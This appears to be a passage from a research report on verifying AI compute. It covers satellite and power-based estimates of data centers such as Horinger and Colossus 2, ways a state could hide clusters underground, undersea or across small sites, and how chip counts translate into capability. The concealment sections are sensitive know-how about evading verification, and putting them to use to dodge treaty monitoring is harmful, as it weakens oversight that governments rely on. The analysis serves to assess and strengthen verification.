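| Colossus 2, Tennessee | Nvidia | 946 MW | 1,112,000 H100e | 0.85 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Nvidia | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e | 0.81 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e | 1.27 |
| Bayin Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | Huawei Ascend 910C | 221 MW | 123,000 H100e | 1.80 |
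| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e | 2.10 |

Horinger has 18 percent of Colossus 2's power but only 7 percent of its computing capacity, so an analyst who compared only megawatts would overestimate Horinger's relative computing capacity by a factor of about 2.5. The same mistake is possible within the United States, where New Carlisle has the most power but ranks third in computing capacity. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) compared equipment instead of buildings and found a similar ratio, with Nvidia's Blackwell system performing 2.6 times as many calculations per watt as Huawei's system of 384 Ascend 910C chips.

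Empty racks may explain part of Horinger's high ratio of power to computing capacity. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips the buildings can hold by 76 percent, the reported share of racks in use in the area. If the 170 megawatts is what the buildings could draw when full, filling every rack would lower the ratio to about 1.6 kilowatts per H100e.

The error in the cooling model matters less. If the true IT power is 1.4 times higher or lower than 170 megawatts, Horinger has between 58,000 and 113,000 H100e, and the upper figure is still only a tenth of Colossus 2. If the buildings held Nvidia Blackwells instead of Huawei chips, 170 megawatts would support about 200,000 H100e. Chinese companies obtain banned Nvidia chips, but Huawei is unlikely to fill its own data center with a competitor's product, so the estimate is more reliable here than at a site with an unknown owner.

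Horinger's history also shows how an analyst decides that a building is in use. Clearing began in October 2023 in three zones, one of which never got the dense cooling equipment that AI chips need. In June 2025, Epoch AI judged the first building operational because it looked finished and some of its fans had colored fringes in the photograph. Satellites record different colors a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning blade appears in a slightly different place in each color. In March 2026, the fourth building had cooling towers but no water vapor above them, and a crane still stood over it. By May, its fans were turning and cars were parked outside.

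The time between satellite photographs limits how precisely an observer can date a building's opening. Horinger's fifth building was unfinished in an image from May 12, 2026, and operational in one from August 18. Its opening raised the site's computing capacity from 41,000 to 81,000 H100e, so for part of that summer an observer relying on the May image could have underestimated the site's capacity by about half.

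Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 351 megawatts and 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028, assuming the sixth building opens on schedule with Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips. Power would roughly double, while computing capacity would rise by about three-quarters.

### Whether the machines are running

A site's cooling equipment indicates how much power it could draw, which is more than it uses. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is 60 to 80 percent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Heat is a more direct sign of use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests using infrared satellites to find working data centers, which may stay in a narrow temperature range all day because their chips and cooling run continuously.

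In December 2025 the British company SatVu (2025) published a thermal image of a large bitcoin-mining site in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 meters. In a statement quoted in *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, SatVu claims that the image shows which chillers, transformers and electrical yards are active and which are dormant. At that resolution an analyst can see which part of a campus is hot but cannot count fans, since even a 5.5-meter fan is less than two pixels wide. Heat alone also doesn't identify a site as an AI data center, because bitcoin mines give off heat too.

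In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, SatVu also markets thermal imagery as a way to detect when a data center starts operating. It could not yet provide this service when it released the Rockdale image. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that the image came from an earlier satellite whose camera had since failed, and that the company had no satellite in orbit at the time. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones, which are sharper but require access to the airspace, so they are of little help for observing a rival state.

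Gas turbines, which many new sites use while they wait for a grid connection, can be distinguished from backup generators by their larger size and round exhaust stacks. 404 Media quotes an Epoch AI entry that combined photographs with posts by Musk to conclude that 110,000 Blackwell chips were operating. The photographs showed turbines that looked connected, with little construction around them. Neither source would have been enough alone, since turbines do not reveal the number of chips and Musk has reason to exaggerate.

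Grid operators also publish some information. In 2024, MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, listed announced new loads, many of them large data centers. Utility records could in principle reveal more, because a data center's demand hardly varies between day and night. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smelters, paper mills and chip factories also have flat demand, and that the United States alone has 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some drawing up to 500 megawatts. Reading those records also requires the utility's cooperation, which a foreign government would not get.

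### The smallest site an image can find

Checking a satellite image of a known address is much easier than searching a whole country for data centers. The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer built a program that judges whether a building in a satellite image is a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

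Four sites are too few to establish a detection rate. A program that could find half of all small data centers would miss all four about one time in 16. Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number of sites above 10 megawatts, which matters just as much. A program that missed a quarter of large sites would have a 6 percent chance of finding them all if there were ten, but only about a one in 5,600 chance if there were 30. They acknowledge that the 10-megawatt limit depends on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

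The limit still makes physical sense, because cooling towers are economical only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt data center can fit on 2,000 square meters, and a row of large cooling towers would look unusual beside a building that small. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have cooling towers. A one-megawatt site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. At 100 kilowatts, the computers fit in a 12-meter shipping container with an ordinary air conditioner.

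China's computing is easier to find because its chips are less efficient, so a limit in megawatts corresponds to less computing capacity there. A 10-megawatt site holds almost 12,000 H100e at Colossus 2's ratio but fewer than 5,000 at Horinger's.

False alarms are the other difficulty in a wide search. Suppose a country has 100 large data centers among a million buildings of similar size. A program that found all 100 but wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest would return about 10,000 false alarms. People would then have to examine each flagged building or compare the list with power and permit records.

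General-purpose image models do much worse than Clymer's program did on large sites. *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026) tested seven of them on identifying ten kinds of infrastructure, by training a simple classifier on each model's output. It scored them by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real sites found with the share of flagged sites that are real. The best F1 for data centers was 0.51, compared with 0.29 for a baseline using random features. A score of 0.51 means, roughly, that the model misses half the data centers and that half the buildings it flags are something else. The best F1 for transmission substations, which help analysts confirm a data center, was 0.20. The models had no special training for this task, and a government with thousands of labeled images could surely improve on them.

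### How much of the world the count covers

Epoch AI's database covered about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity when it launched in November 2025, and an estimated 44 percent, at 86 sites, on September 16, 2026. In late November it had 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. On December 3 Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. The interval is wide because both the capacity of the covered sites and the world total are estimates.

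Most of the sites are in the United States, including 14 in Texas and seven each in Ohio and Virginia. The five largest by computing capacity are all American. To balance this, Epoch AI includes smaller sites abroad than it does in the United States. The two sites in Inner Mongolia together hold about 204,000 H100 equivalents, roughly a ninth of the 1.8 million in China at the end of 2025, according to outside estimates.

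The imbalance exists partly because the biggest sites are American and partly because many American local governments put permits online. An application for gas turbines may include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of planned buildings. Rules vary by state and county, so this evidence is patchy even in the United States. For China, Epoch AI relies more on imagery, company statements and press reports, though local officials publish some useful notices. In September 2026, for example, officials announced that Horinger's second building had passed a completion filing, and Epoch AI used this to estimate that the building would open in December.

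The lack of Chinese permits affects forecasts more than estimates of present capacity. Satellite images show finished buildings as well in Inner Mongolia as in Texas, but American records also show planned buildings before anyone clears the land. A press report that Horinger might grow to 50 buildings remains unconfirmed. Forecasts comparing the two countries' capacity two or three years ahead will therefore tend to leave out more of China's.

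Sites below 100 megawatts are another gap. At Horinger's ratio, 100 Chinese sites of 20 megawatts each would hold about 950,000 H100e, more than half the outside estimate for the country. Each would be large enough for Clymer's program to recognize, but someone would first have to look in the right places.

### What the roof conceals

In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking computing power, because it is hard to tell from them how many chips there are, what type they are and how much power they draw. Epoch AI has since shown that it can estimate power fairly well. Its chip estimates still depend mostly on sources other than the images, and a wrong guess about the type of chip can more than double or halve the estimate.

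Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. Cooling equipment helps because AI chips produce far more heat per square meter than ordinary servers, and Epoch AI used this clue to exclude one of Horinger's three zones. But cooling equipment cannot separate AI from other dense computing, such as bitcoin mining.

An image also cannot identify a building's tenant, and the rental contract is often secret. Epoch AI describes the chips at Ulanqab as "possibly" owned and used by ByteDance. The world's fifth-largest site by power, at 473 megawatts, is in Johor, Malaysia, where Oracle runs the cluster for ByteDance. Whether an analyst counts such a site toward China's total or someone else's depends on the contract.

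An image also cannot show whether the chips are training a new model or answering users' questions. VNET, which operates the Ulanqab campus, says the campus handles training-related requests. That is helpful, but VNET is looking for customers. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia. TechNode (2026), citing a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, reports that DeepSeek intends to use them to answer users and has no current plan to train models there. At the ratio Epoch AI uses for Horinger's sixth building, those chips would equal about 78,000 H100e. A foreign analyst who saw only the finished building might count them toward DeepSeek's next training run.

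Even at a site devoted to training, the total capacity may exceed what a single run could use. Epoch AI treats buildings up to about 10 kilometers apart as one data center, whether or not a network connects them. A single run could use several buildings if a fast network linked them, but the cables run underground, where satellites can't see them.

### Who sells the images

Epoch AI buys most of its detailed satellite images from companies such as Vantor in the United States and Airbus in Europe, through an intermediary called SkyWatch. The Federation of American Scientists gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Photographing a five-square-kilometer campus is cheap, but photographing all of China once, about 9.6 million square kilometers, would cost around $144 million at the lowest price. Images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 are free and frequent,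 but they show only cleared land and large buildings. A sensible approach is to search these first and buy detailed images only of promising sites.

Governments have some control over which images satellite companies sell. American satellite operators need a license from the Department of Commerce, which can restrict some operators for national security reasons. A 1996 law barred American companies from selling images of Israel sharper than those generally available from foreign sellers. In March 2025, the US government suspended Ukraine's access to American commercial imagery for several days. It could limit images of American data centers in the same way, though Airbus and Chinese operators could still take them.

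Such limits would hurt independent researchers more than rival governments. The United States and China both have military reconnaissance satellites, and Chinese companies also sell high-resolution images. Each government could keep estimating the power of the other's data centers, but small institutes would find it harder to publish estimates that both sides could check.

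## Hiding a data center on purpose

Joshua Clymer's program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample, but nobody had tried to hide those buildings. A state that feared sabotage, or that meant to break an agreement it had signed, would try to hide its data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state did this, observers could not rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents.

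Koopmanschap and Barten consider the upper end of their range difficult to hide. A large site has more employees who might become whistleblowers. Chip records also limit the size of a hidden cluster, but only loosely, because thorough tracing would still leave about a million H100e without a known owner, enough for ten clusters of 100,000. Power is a better reason to doubt that a large cluster could be hidden. A cluster of 100,000 H100e needs about 85 megawatts at Colossus 2's ratio of power to computing capacity and 210 at Horinger's. Horinger's five operating buildings now have less than 210 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they did not study concealment closely and that their range is very uncertain.

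How much a cluster of this size matters depends on what the other side is trying to prevent. Four of the eight proposed agreements they compare would cap training runs, at limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 calculations. The table shows how long a hidden cluster would take to reach each limit, assuming each H100e performs 10^15 calculations a second and training uses a third of that capacity.

| Hidden cluster | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^27 |
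|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 3.5 days | 5 weeks | 9.5 years |
| 100,000 H100e | 8 hours | 3.5 days | 11 months |

A cluster of 10,000 H100e would exceed the strictest limit within a week but would be obsolete long before it reached the loosest one. Koopmanschap and Barten expect any limit will have to fall over time, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model. Lower limits would make smaller hidden sites matter more.

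### Underground

Satellites cannot photograph the inside of a mine or a cavern. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) judge underground sites easier to run than underwater ones because technicians can reach the machines. Koopmanschap and Barten note that seismic sensors can pick up the vibration of compressors and fans through rock. The sensors have to be placed near the site, so they can confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a whole country.

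Digging leaves traces that satellites can photograph, such as tunnel entrances, new roads and piles of rock. Computers also turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, so an underground cluster of 100,000 H100e would have to release roughly 100 to 200 megawatts of heat into the air or water outside.

The best-known precedent is Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about it in September 2009, days before the United States, Britain and France revealed it, and American officials said they had known about the site for years. Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, which need far less power than a data center with 100,000 H100e, so the data center ought to be harder to hide. But we can't infer from this case how often such searches succeed, because nobody can count the sites that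 intelligence agencies missed.

### Under the sea

Companies have put small data centers on the seabed, where cold water replaces the cooling equipment that analysts look for in satellite images of sites on land. Microsoft ran a capsule of 864 servers off the Orkney Islands from 2018 to 2020. Less than 1 percent of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. Microsoft ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander runs the only commercial sites. Its newest site, near Shanghai, is only partly under water and was drawing 2.3 megawatts in May 2026.

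Teague and colleagues asked whether a state could train a frontier model underwater on 100,000 H100e. They estimate that the cluster would need 150 to 200 megawatts, or 75 to 100 pods of 2 megawatts each. No one has verifiably submerged a pod that large. The main obstacle would be repairs, rather than power or cooling, since undersea cables already carry gigawatts. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every half hour.

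That comparison overstates the need for divers. Meta reported that automatic systems handled all but three of the interruptions without significant manual work. Still, technicians on land can replace a faulty part or clean an optical connector within hours, while the operator of a sealed pod has to raise it first. Teague and colleagues think a state could make up for this with spare chips and connections if it accepted high costs and long delays, which would make sense only if its main aim was concealment.

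They find that an observer would have trouble detecting a cluster that was already running. The warming of the water around it is approximately:

temperature rise = heat released / (heat capacity of water × current speed × cluster width × mixing depth)

Thermal satellites could help find clusters that release their heat into sheltered bays and lakes, but not those on most open coasts. A cubic meter of seawater needs about 4 million joules to warm by one degree. In a current of half a meter a second, a cluster 100 meters wide that released 200 megawatts into a layer 10 meters deep would therefore warm the water by about 0.1°C. This would not stand out, because the sea surface naturally varies by 0.3 to 0.5°C. In nearly still water, the same calculation gives a rise of 0.7°C or more.

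Listening works slightly better. The transformers in such a cluster would hum steadily at twice the frequency of the electricity supply, and Teague and colleagues estimate that a sensor could detect the hum from about 5 to 20 kilometers away. A state's territorial waters extend 22 kilometers from the coast, so a rival would usually have to place its sensors inside them. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations also hum at this frequency. A single offshore wind turbine would probably be louder than the whole cluster, according to the study's rough estimate, which could be wrong by 15 decibels either way. An inspector would therefore need sonar images of the seabed to be sure what was there.

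Construction would be much more visible. Only about 60 ships lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay power cables of the size required. These ships carry transponders, and radar satellites can spot a ship that has switched its transponder off. The pods need submarine-like pressure hulls, which only 14 to 17 countries can build. Observers would miss the cable-laying if it happened before they began watching, though ships returning for repairs might still reveal the site. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state is less likely to hide a data center at sea than on land.

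### Inside other industrial buildings

They consider an ordinary industrial building the easiest place to start. The chips can arrive in normal deliveries, workers can come and go without attracting notice, and little unusual construction is needed. They concede that once such a site is running, it may be easier to find than an underwater one.

A data center is harder to find when many other buildings look similar. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts. The estimate is probably too low because it missed many Chinese sites, but an intelligence agency could examine that many one at a time. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of businesses in the United States alone use electricity on that scale.

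Among American commercial buildings, 43 percent of those larger than 18,500 square meters have cooling towers, which are rare on smaller ones. An observer would therefore need to know how much heat a large building gives off and whether the business supposedly inside could explain it. Many businesses could explain 10 megawatts, but the candidates at 100 or 200 megawatts are mostly smelters, chemical plants, bitcoin mines and other data centers. Observers can check whether a supposed smelter takes in ore and ships out metal.

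An ordinary data center is the hardest of these to tell apart from a secret AI project, because an observer might believe a false account of what its computers are doing.

### Spread over many small sites

A state could also divide a training run among sites too small to attract attention. This is difficult because the thousands of chips in a normal run have to combine their results after every step, which takes very fast connections. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centers in 2023, but over its own high-speed network. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine the changes, so an ordinary internet connection may be enough.

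The American company Prime Intellect used such a method in late 2024 to train a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens, using at most 112 H100s at a time on three continents. By the rule of six calculations per weight per token, this took about 6 × 10^22 calculations, a fifth of what GPT-3 needed in 2020. Later runs have been larger. The largest successful one has reached about 0.1 percent of the scale of a frontier model, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on the writer Scott Alexander's blog. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, frontier models were at that scale roughly four years earlier.

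These projects relied on whatever machines and connections their participants had, so they do not show what a state could do with its own chips and private cables between sites. But they all used specialized AI chips. The blog post cites an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, and no government could use that many in secret.

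Dividing a project also gives observers more sites to find. Suppose a single site of 100,000 H100e has a 40 percent chance of escaping notice. If the state builds ten sites of 10,000 instead, each needs a 91 percent chance for the whole project to stay as well hidden, because 0.91^10 is about 0.4. With 100 sites of 1,000, each needs a 99 percent chance. A site of 1,000 H100e draws only about a megawatt, so satellites alone might well miss it 99 times in 100, but its staff and chip suppliers would also have to keep the secret. An observer who found one such site would have found only 1 percent of the project, but would have proof that something was hidden and might be able to trace the rest.

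### Combining several kinds of evidence

No single method finds every site, so observers combine several. If chip records, satellite images and power data each miss a hidden site 40 percent of the time, and they fail independently, all three miss it 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4 percent of the time. An independent human source with the same failure rate would reduce this to 2.6 percent. If they all fail for the same reason, the figure stays at 40 percent, and adding more methods doesn't reduce it.

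Real methods fall somewhere in between. Let c be the chance that a common cause defeats all three, and let r be the chance that each method misses the site when there is no common cause:

chance that all three miss = c + (1 − c) × r³

For each method still to miss 40 percent of sites overall, c + (1 − c) × r must equal 0.4. The result rises quickly with the share of failures that the methods have in common:

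| Share of each method's failures due to a common cause | Chance that all three miss |
|---|---|
| None | 6.4% |
| A quarter | 13% |
| Half | 21% |
| Three-quarters | 30% |
| All | 40% |

Imagery and power data come closest to being independent of each other. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a site that looks like an ordinary building may use an unusual amount of electricity, and the reverse. But a site that generated its own power would not appear in utility records, even if a rival could read them. American technology companies increasingly build their own power plants, so a missing grid connection may soon stop looking suspicious.

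Chip records and human sources can fail for the same reason. Analysts learn about smuggled chips largely from informants, prosecutors and journalists, so a state that silences its people also makes the chip records less complete. Imagery depends on human sources too, because even intelligence agencies need leads to know where to look.

All four methods work less well on a small site, which needs fewer chips, fewer staff, less power and only ordinary cooling. The 6.4 percent figure is therefore more realistic for a cluster of 100,000 H100e than for one of 10,000. A competent state would also know about all four methods and try to defeat them, which makes them more likely to fail together.

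The way an agency combines evidence also affects the number of false alarms. Suppose three independent methods each flag 60 percent of hidden sites and 1 percent of ordinary buildings. In a country with a million candidate buildings, an agency that investigates every building flagged by at least one method would find 94 percent of hidden sites but also investigate about 30,000 innocent buildings. If it required at least two methods to agree, it would find 65 percent of hidden sites and investigate about 300 innocent buildings.

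### The covert project in AI 2040

The most detailed estimate of how much a state could hide is in a supplement to "AI 2040: Plan A," a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the scenario as a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. In it, the United States and China agree to put nearly all AI chips in data centers that both can inspect, and the supplement estimates how many chips China could hide.

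Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, summarizes the method for locating chips in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Most chips are in data centers too large to hide, and investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The project estimates that investigators could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips.

The supplement gives an 80 percent interval of 0.1 to 1.4 percent for the share of the world's AI compute China could divert, according to a passage a reader quoted under the group's follow-up post, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*. This assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently, that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement, and that the United States gets no "unambiguous evidence of violation." American officials might suspect a hidden project of this size without being able to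 prove it. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100 equivalents, which doesn't account for the chance that the United States later finds the project.

One branch of the scenario follows a secret Chinese project with about 500,000 H100e, built under a hydroelectric dam. That is 0.25 percent of the roughly 200 million H100e that the scenario assumes exist worldwide at the start of 2029, but five times the upper end of Koopmanschap and Barten's range. The difference arises largely because the AI Futures Project assumes about ten times as many chips worldwide as there were at the end of 2025.

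The AI Futures Project expects investigators to miss only 1.5 percent of the world's stock of AI chips, but present evidence suggests that finding the other 98.5 percent would be too optimistic today. Researchers using public sources have traced only 78 percent of the stock, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e), to a known owner. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 3 percent of the stock at the end of 2025, or 660,000 H100e. Governments could trace more chips by demanding sales records that researchers cannot see. The smuggled share would also shrink as the total grows, since 660,000 H100e would be only 0.33 percent of a stock of 200 million. The 98.5 percent figure is therefore much more plausible for 2029 than for 2026, provided smuggling does not grow as fast as the total.

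The scenario's designers think a hidden project would progress slowly. They estimate that a developer with a tenth of the compute would take six times as long (80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8 times) to get through an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. According to Alexander, they concluded that a secret project with 1.5 percent of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

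The group's follow-up post reports that many team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that their uncertainty is still substantial. They don't know how soon each side could be confident that nobody can steal its models, and they want better estimates of how much a secret project could gain through distillation. Most of their uncertainty about the effect of reduced compute comes from not knowing how fast algorithms are improving now.

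Readers questioned whether limited compute would slow a project that much. One argued that 1.5 million H100e could simulate a very large number of human brains, if each needs about a petaflop, and asked what would stop the project from rediscovering banned algorithms. One of the scenario's designers replied that under the plan the open projects grow mainly by adding compute, which a hidden project cannot copy as it can an algorithm. This holds only if nobody finds a method that needs far less compute. Counting chips could not reveal such a method.

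In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman disputes the claim that the agreement would not require trust. He argues that each side would still have to trust the other's initial declaration of its chips, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes. The declaration is the weakest point, because later checks would miss any chip left out of it. Friedman also notes that, by the project's own assessment, many of the systems it needs do not exist yet.

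### What declarations and inspections add

Without an agreement, an observer who finds an unknown data center still has to work out what it is for. If both sides have agreed to declare all their large AI sites, an undeclared one is a violation whatever it is used for. Declarations also narrow the search to buildings that are not on the list, and each side can check the list against its own satellite images and chip records.

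Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors also followed every new chip from the factory, observers would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. After that, a hidden stock could not grow, which is why the initial declaration matters so much.

Inspectors at the declared sites could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun parts of the work the operator claimed to have done. Suppose an operator secretly replaced 5 percent of a declared training run with something else. An inspector who reran 45 randomly chosen pieces of the run would have about a 90 percent chance of picking at least one false piece, since 0.95^45 is about 0.1. The check works only if the operator cannot predict the inspector's choices and honest work gives the same results when rerun.

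Operators will not want a rival's inspectors to see their models or data. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025), a report from the University of Oxford, proposes instead that the parties install simple monitoring devices in data centers and build a shared data center that both have checked. Computers there could test confidential records without revealing them to either side. Harack and colleagues think this could make rules on data centers verifiable within a few years if governments made a serious effort, but they expect some other AI activities to be harder to verify.

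Inspecting declared sites does not uncover undeclared ones. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq passed the IAEA's inspections of its declared nuclear material while running a secret enrichment program, partly in buildings near the ones inspectors visited. In 1997 the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more sites, including undeclared ones, in countries that accept it. Six of the eight AI proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include challenge inspections, in which one side can demand to see a site it suspects.

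The right to inspect also makes refusal informative. A state may have many innocent reasons to keep foreign ships and sensors away from its coast, so rivals learn little when it does. Teague and colleagues argue that a state would attract much more suspicion if it rejected a treaty clause allowing seabed microphones or regular sonar surveys. That would be true only if the monitoring would reveal little besides hidden data centers, since a navy might refuse it to protect its submarines.

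No such agreement exists for AI. As of September 2026, the United States and China had agreed only to further talks and a channel for reporting incidents. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that American intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor AI compute, which would not depend on a rival's consent. This monitoring could also later give inspectors the reason they need to challenge one site over another.

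## What chips and power say about capability

Even if observers found every data center in a rival country, including the hidden ones, they would still have to work out what the chips inside could produce. The counter-case depends on this step, because a chip count is useful only if observers can infer something from it about the models those chips can train and run. They can estimate fairly reliably how many calculations the chips can perform, but they are much less certain how much capability those calculations yield.

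### From chips to a training run

The compute that goes into training a model is:

training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × time × share of capacity used

A developer with 100,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), each able to perform 10^15 calculations a second, could do about 3.1 × 10^26 calculations in a training run of 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). This assumes the developer uses 40 percent of the chips' capacity, since chips in a training run often wait for data from memory or from each other.

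The largest run with a public estimate is not much bigger. Epoch AI puts Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26. Epoch AI's *Grok 4 training resources* cautions that the figure comes largely from xAI's public statements, which "are often vague."

Outsiders know the speed best of the four terms, because manufacturers publish it. Suppose a satellite-based estimate of the chip count is within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, the run lasted 60 to 120 days, and the developer used 30 to 50 percent of capacity. If every error ran in the same direction, the total could be as low as 1.1 × 10^26 or as high as 7.3 × 10^26. Independent errors would partly cancel, leaving a range of about 1.8 to 5.4 × 10^26, or a factor of 1.7 either way.

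DeepSeek's V3 provides a check on the share of capacity that training uses. An H800 calculates as fast as an H100, so at full speed the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported would have yielded about 9.9 × 10^24 calculations. The rule of six calculations per active weight per token gives 3.3 × 10^24 for the same run, so DeepSeek used about a third of the capacity. The share is probably lower on Huawei's chips. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that large Huawei clusters have historically used their capacity poorly and that developers call the software unstable and badly documented.

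Estimates of individual models' training compute get worse as developers disclose less. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* rates its figure for the Chinese model Doubao-pro as high-precision, because outsiders know the model's size and how much text it trained on. Its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet relies only on Anthropic's comment that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and ranges from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. Its figure for Claude Opus 4 is a guess from the likely size of earlier models. There seems to be no public estimate for the leading closed models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

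### Algorithmic efficiency

Developers get a better model from the same compute each year because they find better algorithms and better training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains how researchers account for this:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a developer's methods are three times as efficient as a year ago, a run of 3.1 × 10^26 calculations produces a model that would have taken 9.3 × 10^26 with the old methods. Observers can learn about the number of calculations from hardware, but not the efficiency of the methods. Published estimates of how fast efficiency grows range from about 3 times a year to about 60, largely because they measure different things.

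The lowest of these comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, who used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 to measure how much compute pre-training, the first stage of training, needed to reach a fixed performance. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports their finding that this compute halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of about 2.7 times a year, which most writers round to 3, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses roughly this range. But the study leaves out the later stages of training, where developers have made much of their progress since 2024.

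Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to include recent models by using a combined capability score, the forerunner of Epoch AI's index. They assumed that a model's score C depends on its training compute F as follows:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is how much extra compute raises the score, and b is the quality of the developer's methods. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four models of different sizes trained in the same way. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models, so the yearly gain in efficiency is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times. The result depends heavily on k, because if extra compute raises scores only slightly, more of the progress must be due to better methods. The Llama 2 models imply a gain of 4 times a year and the Llama 3.1 models 20 times, and the full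 range is from 1 to 50 times.

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In it, Aaron Scher measured catch-up, which is how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls after someone has built it. For each of a dozen levels on Artificial Analysis's index, he tracked the least compute that any model had used to reach that level. The median gain was 16 times a year, and an average weighted toward the levels he trusted most was 57, which he rounds to 60. Gains at individual levels ranged from 2 to 30,000 times a year, because he had at most eight models for each trend line.

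Readers on the forum LessWrong challenged the result of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. One argued that it depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute. Scher removed both models and got estimates of 16 and 44, and the critic conceded the point. The critic's other objections are harder to answer. Developers tune newer models to the benchmarks, and reasoning models make up for less training by using more compute on each answer. Even so, the critic's own forecast for the following year implied a 13-fold fall in the compute needed.

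Tadepalli cites a study of open-weight models by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which found that better algorithms cut the compute needed to run models at a fixed score on science questions by about 3.2 times a year. Prices for a fixed capability have fallen faster, by 9 to 900 times a year, but those figures also reflect cheaper hardware and companies' pricing decisions.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain | Range |
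|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training compute for a fixed performance, 2012–2023 | about 3× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Compute to run a model at a fixed score | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× |
| Ho and colleagues (*A Rosetta Stone*) | Training compute for a fixed score on a combined index | 6× | 1–50× |
| Epoch AI (*The least understood driver*) | All training compute, as a best guess | 10× | 2–50× |
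| MIRI | Training compute to match an existing model, 2023–2025 | 16× or 60× | 2–200× |

The last range in the table surrounds Scher's overall judgment of 20 times a year, which also takes other studies into account.

The catch-up figures are the right ones for estimating how soon a country with fewer chips could match an existing model, but they would mislead an observer estimating how soon that country could overtake the leader. A developer that is catching up can copy published methods, train on the leader's outputs and skip the approaches that failed, while a developer at the frontier can't do any of these things.

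### Where the gains come from

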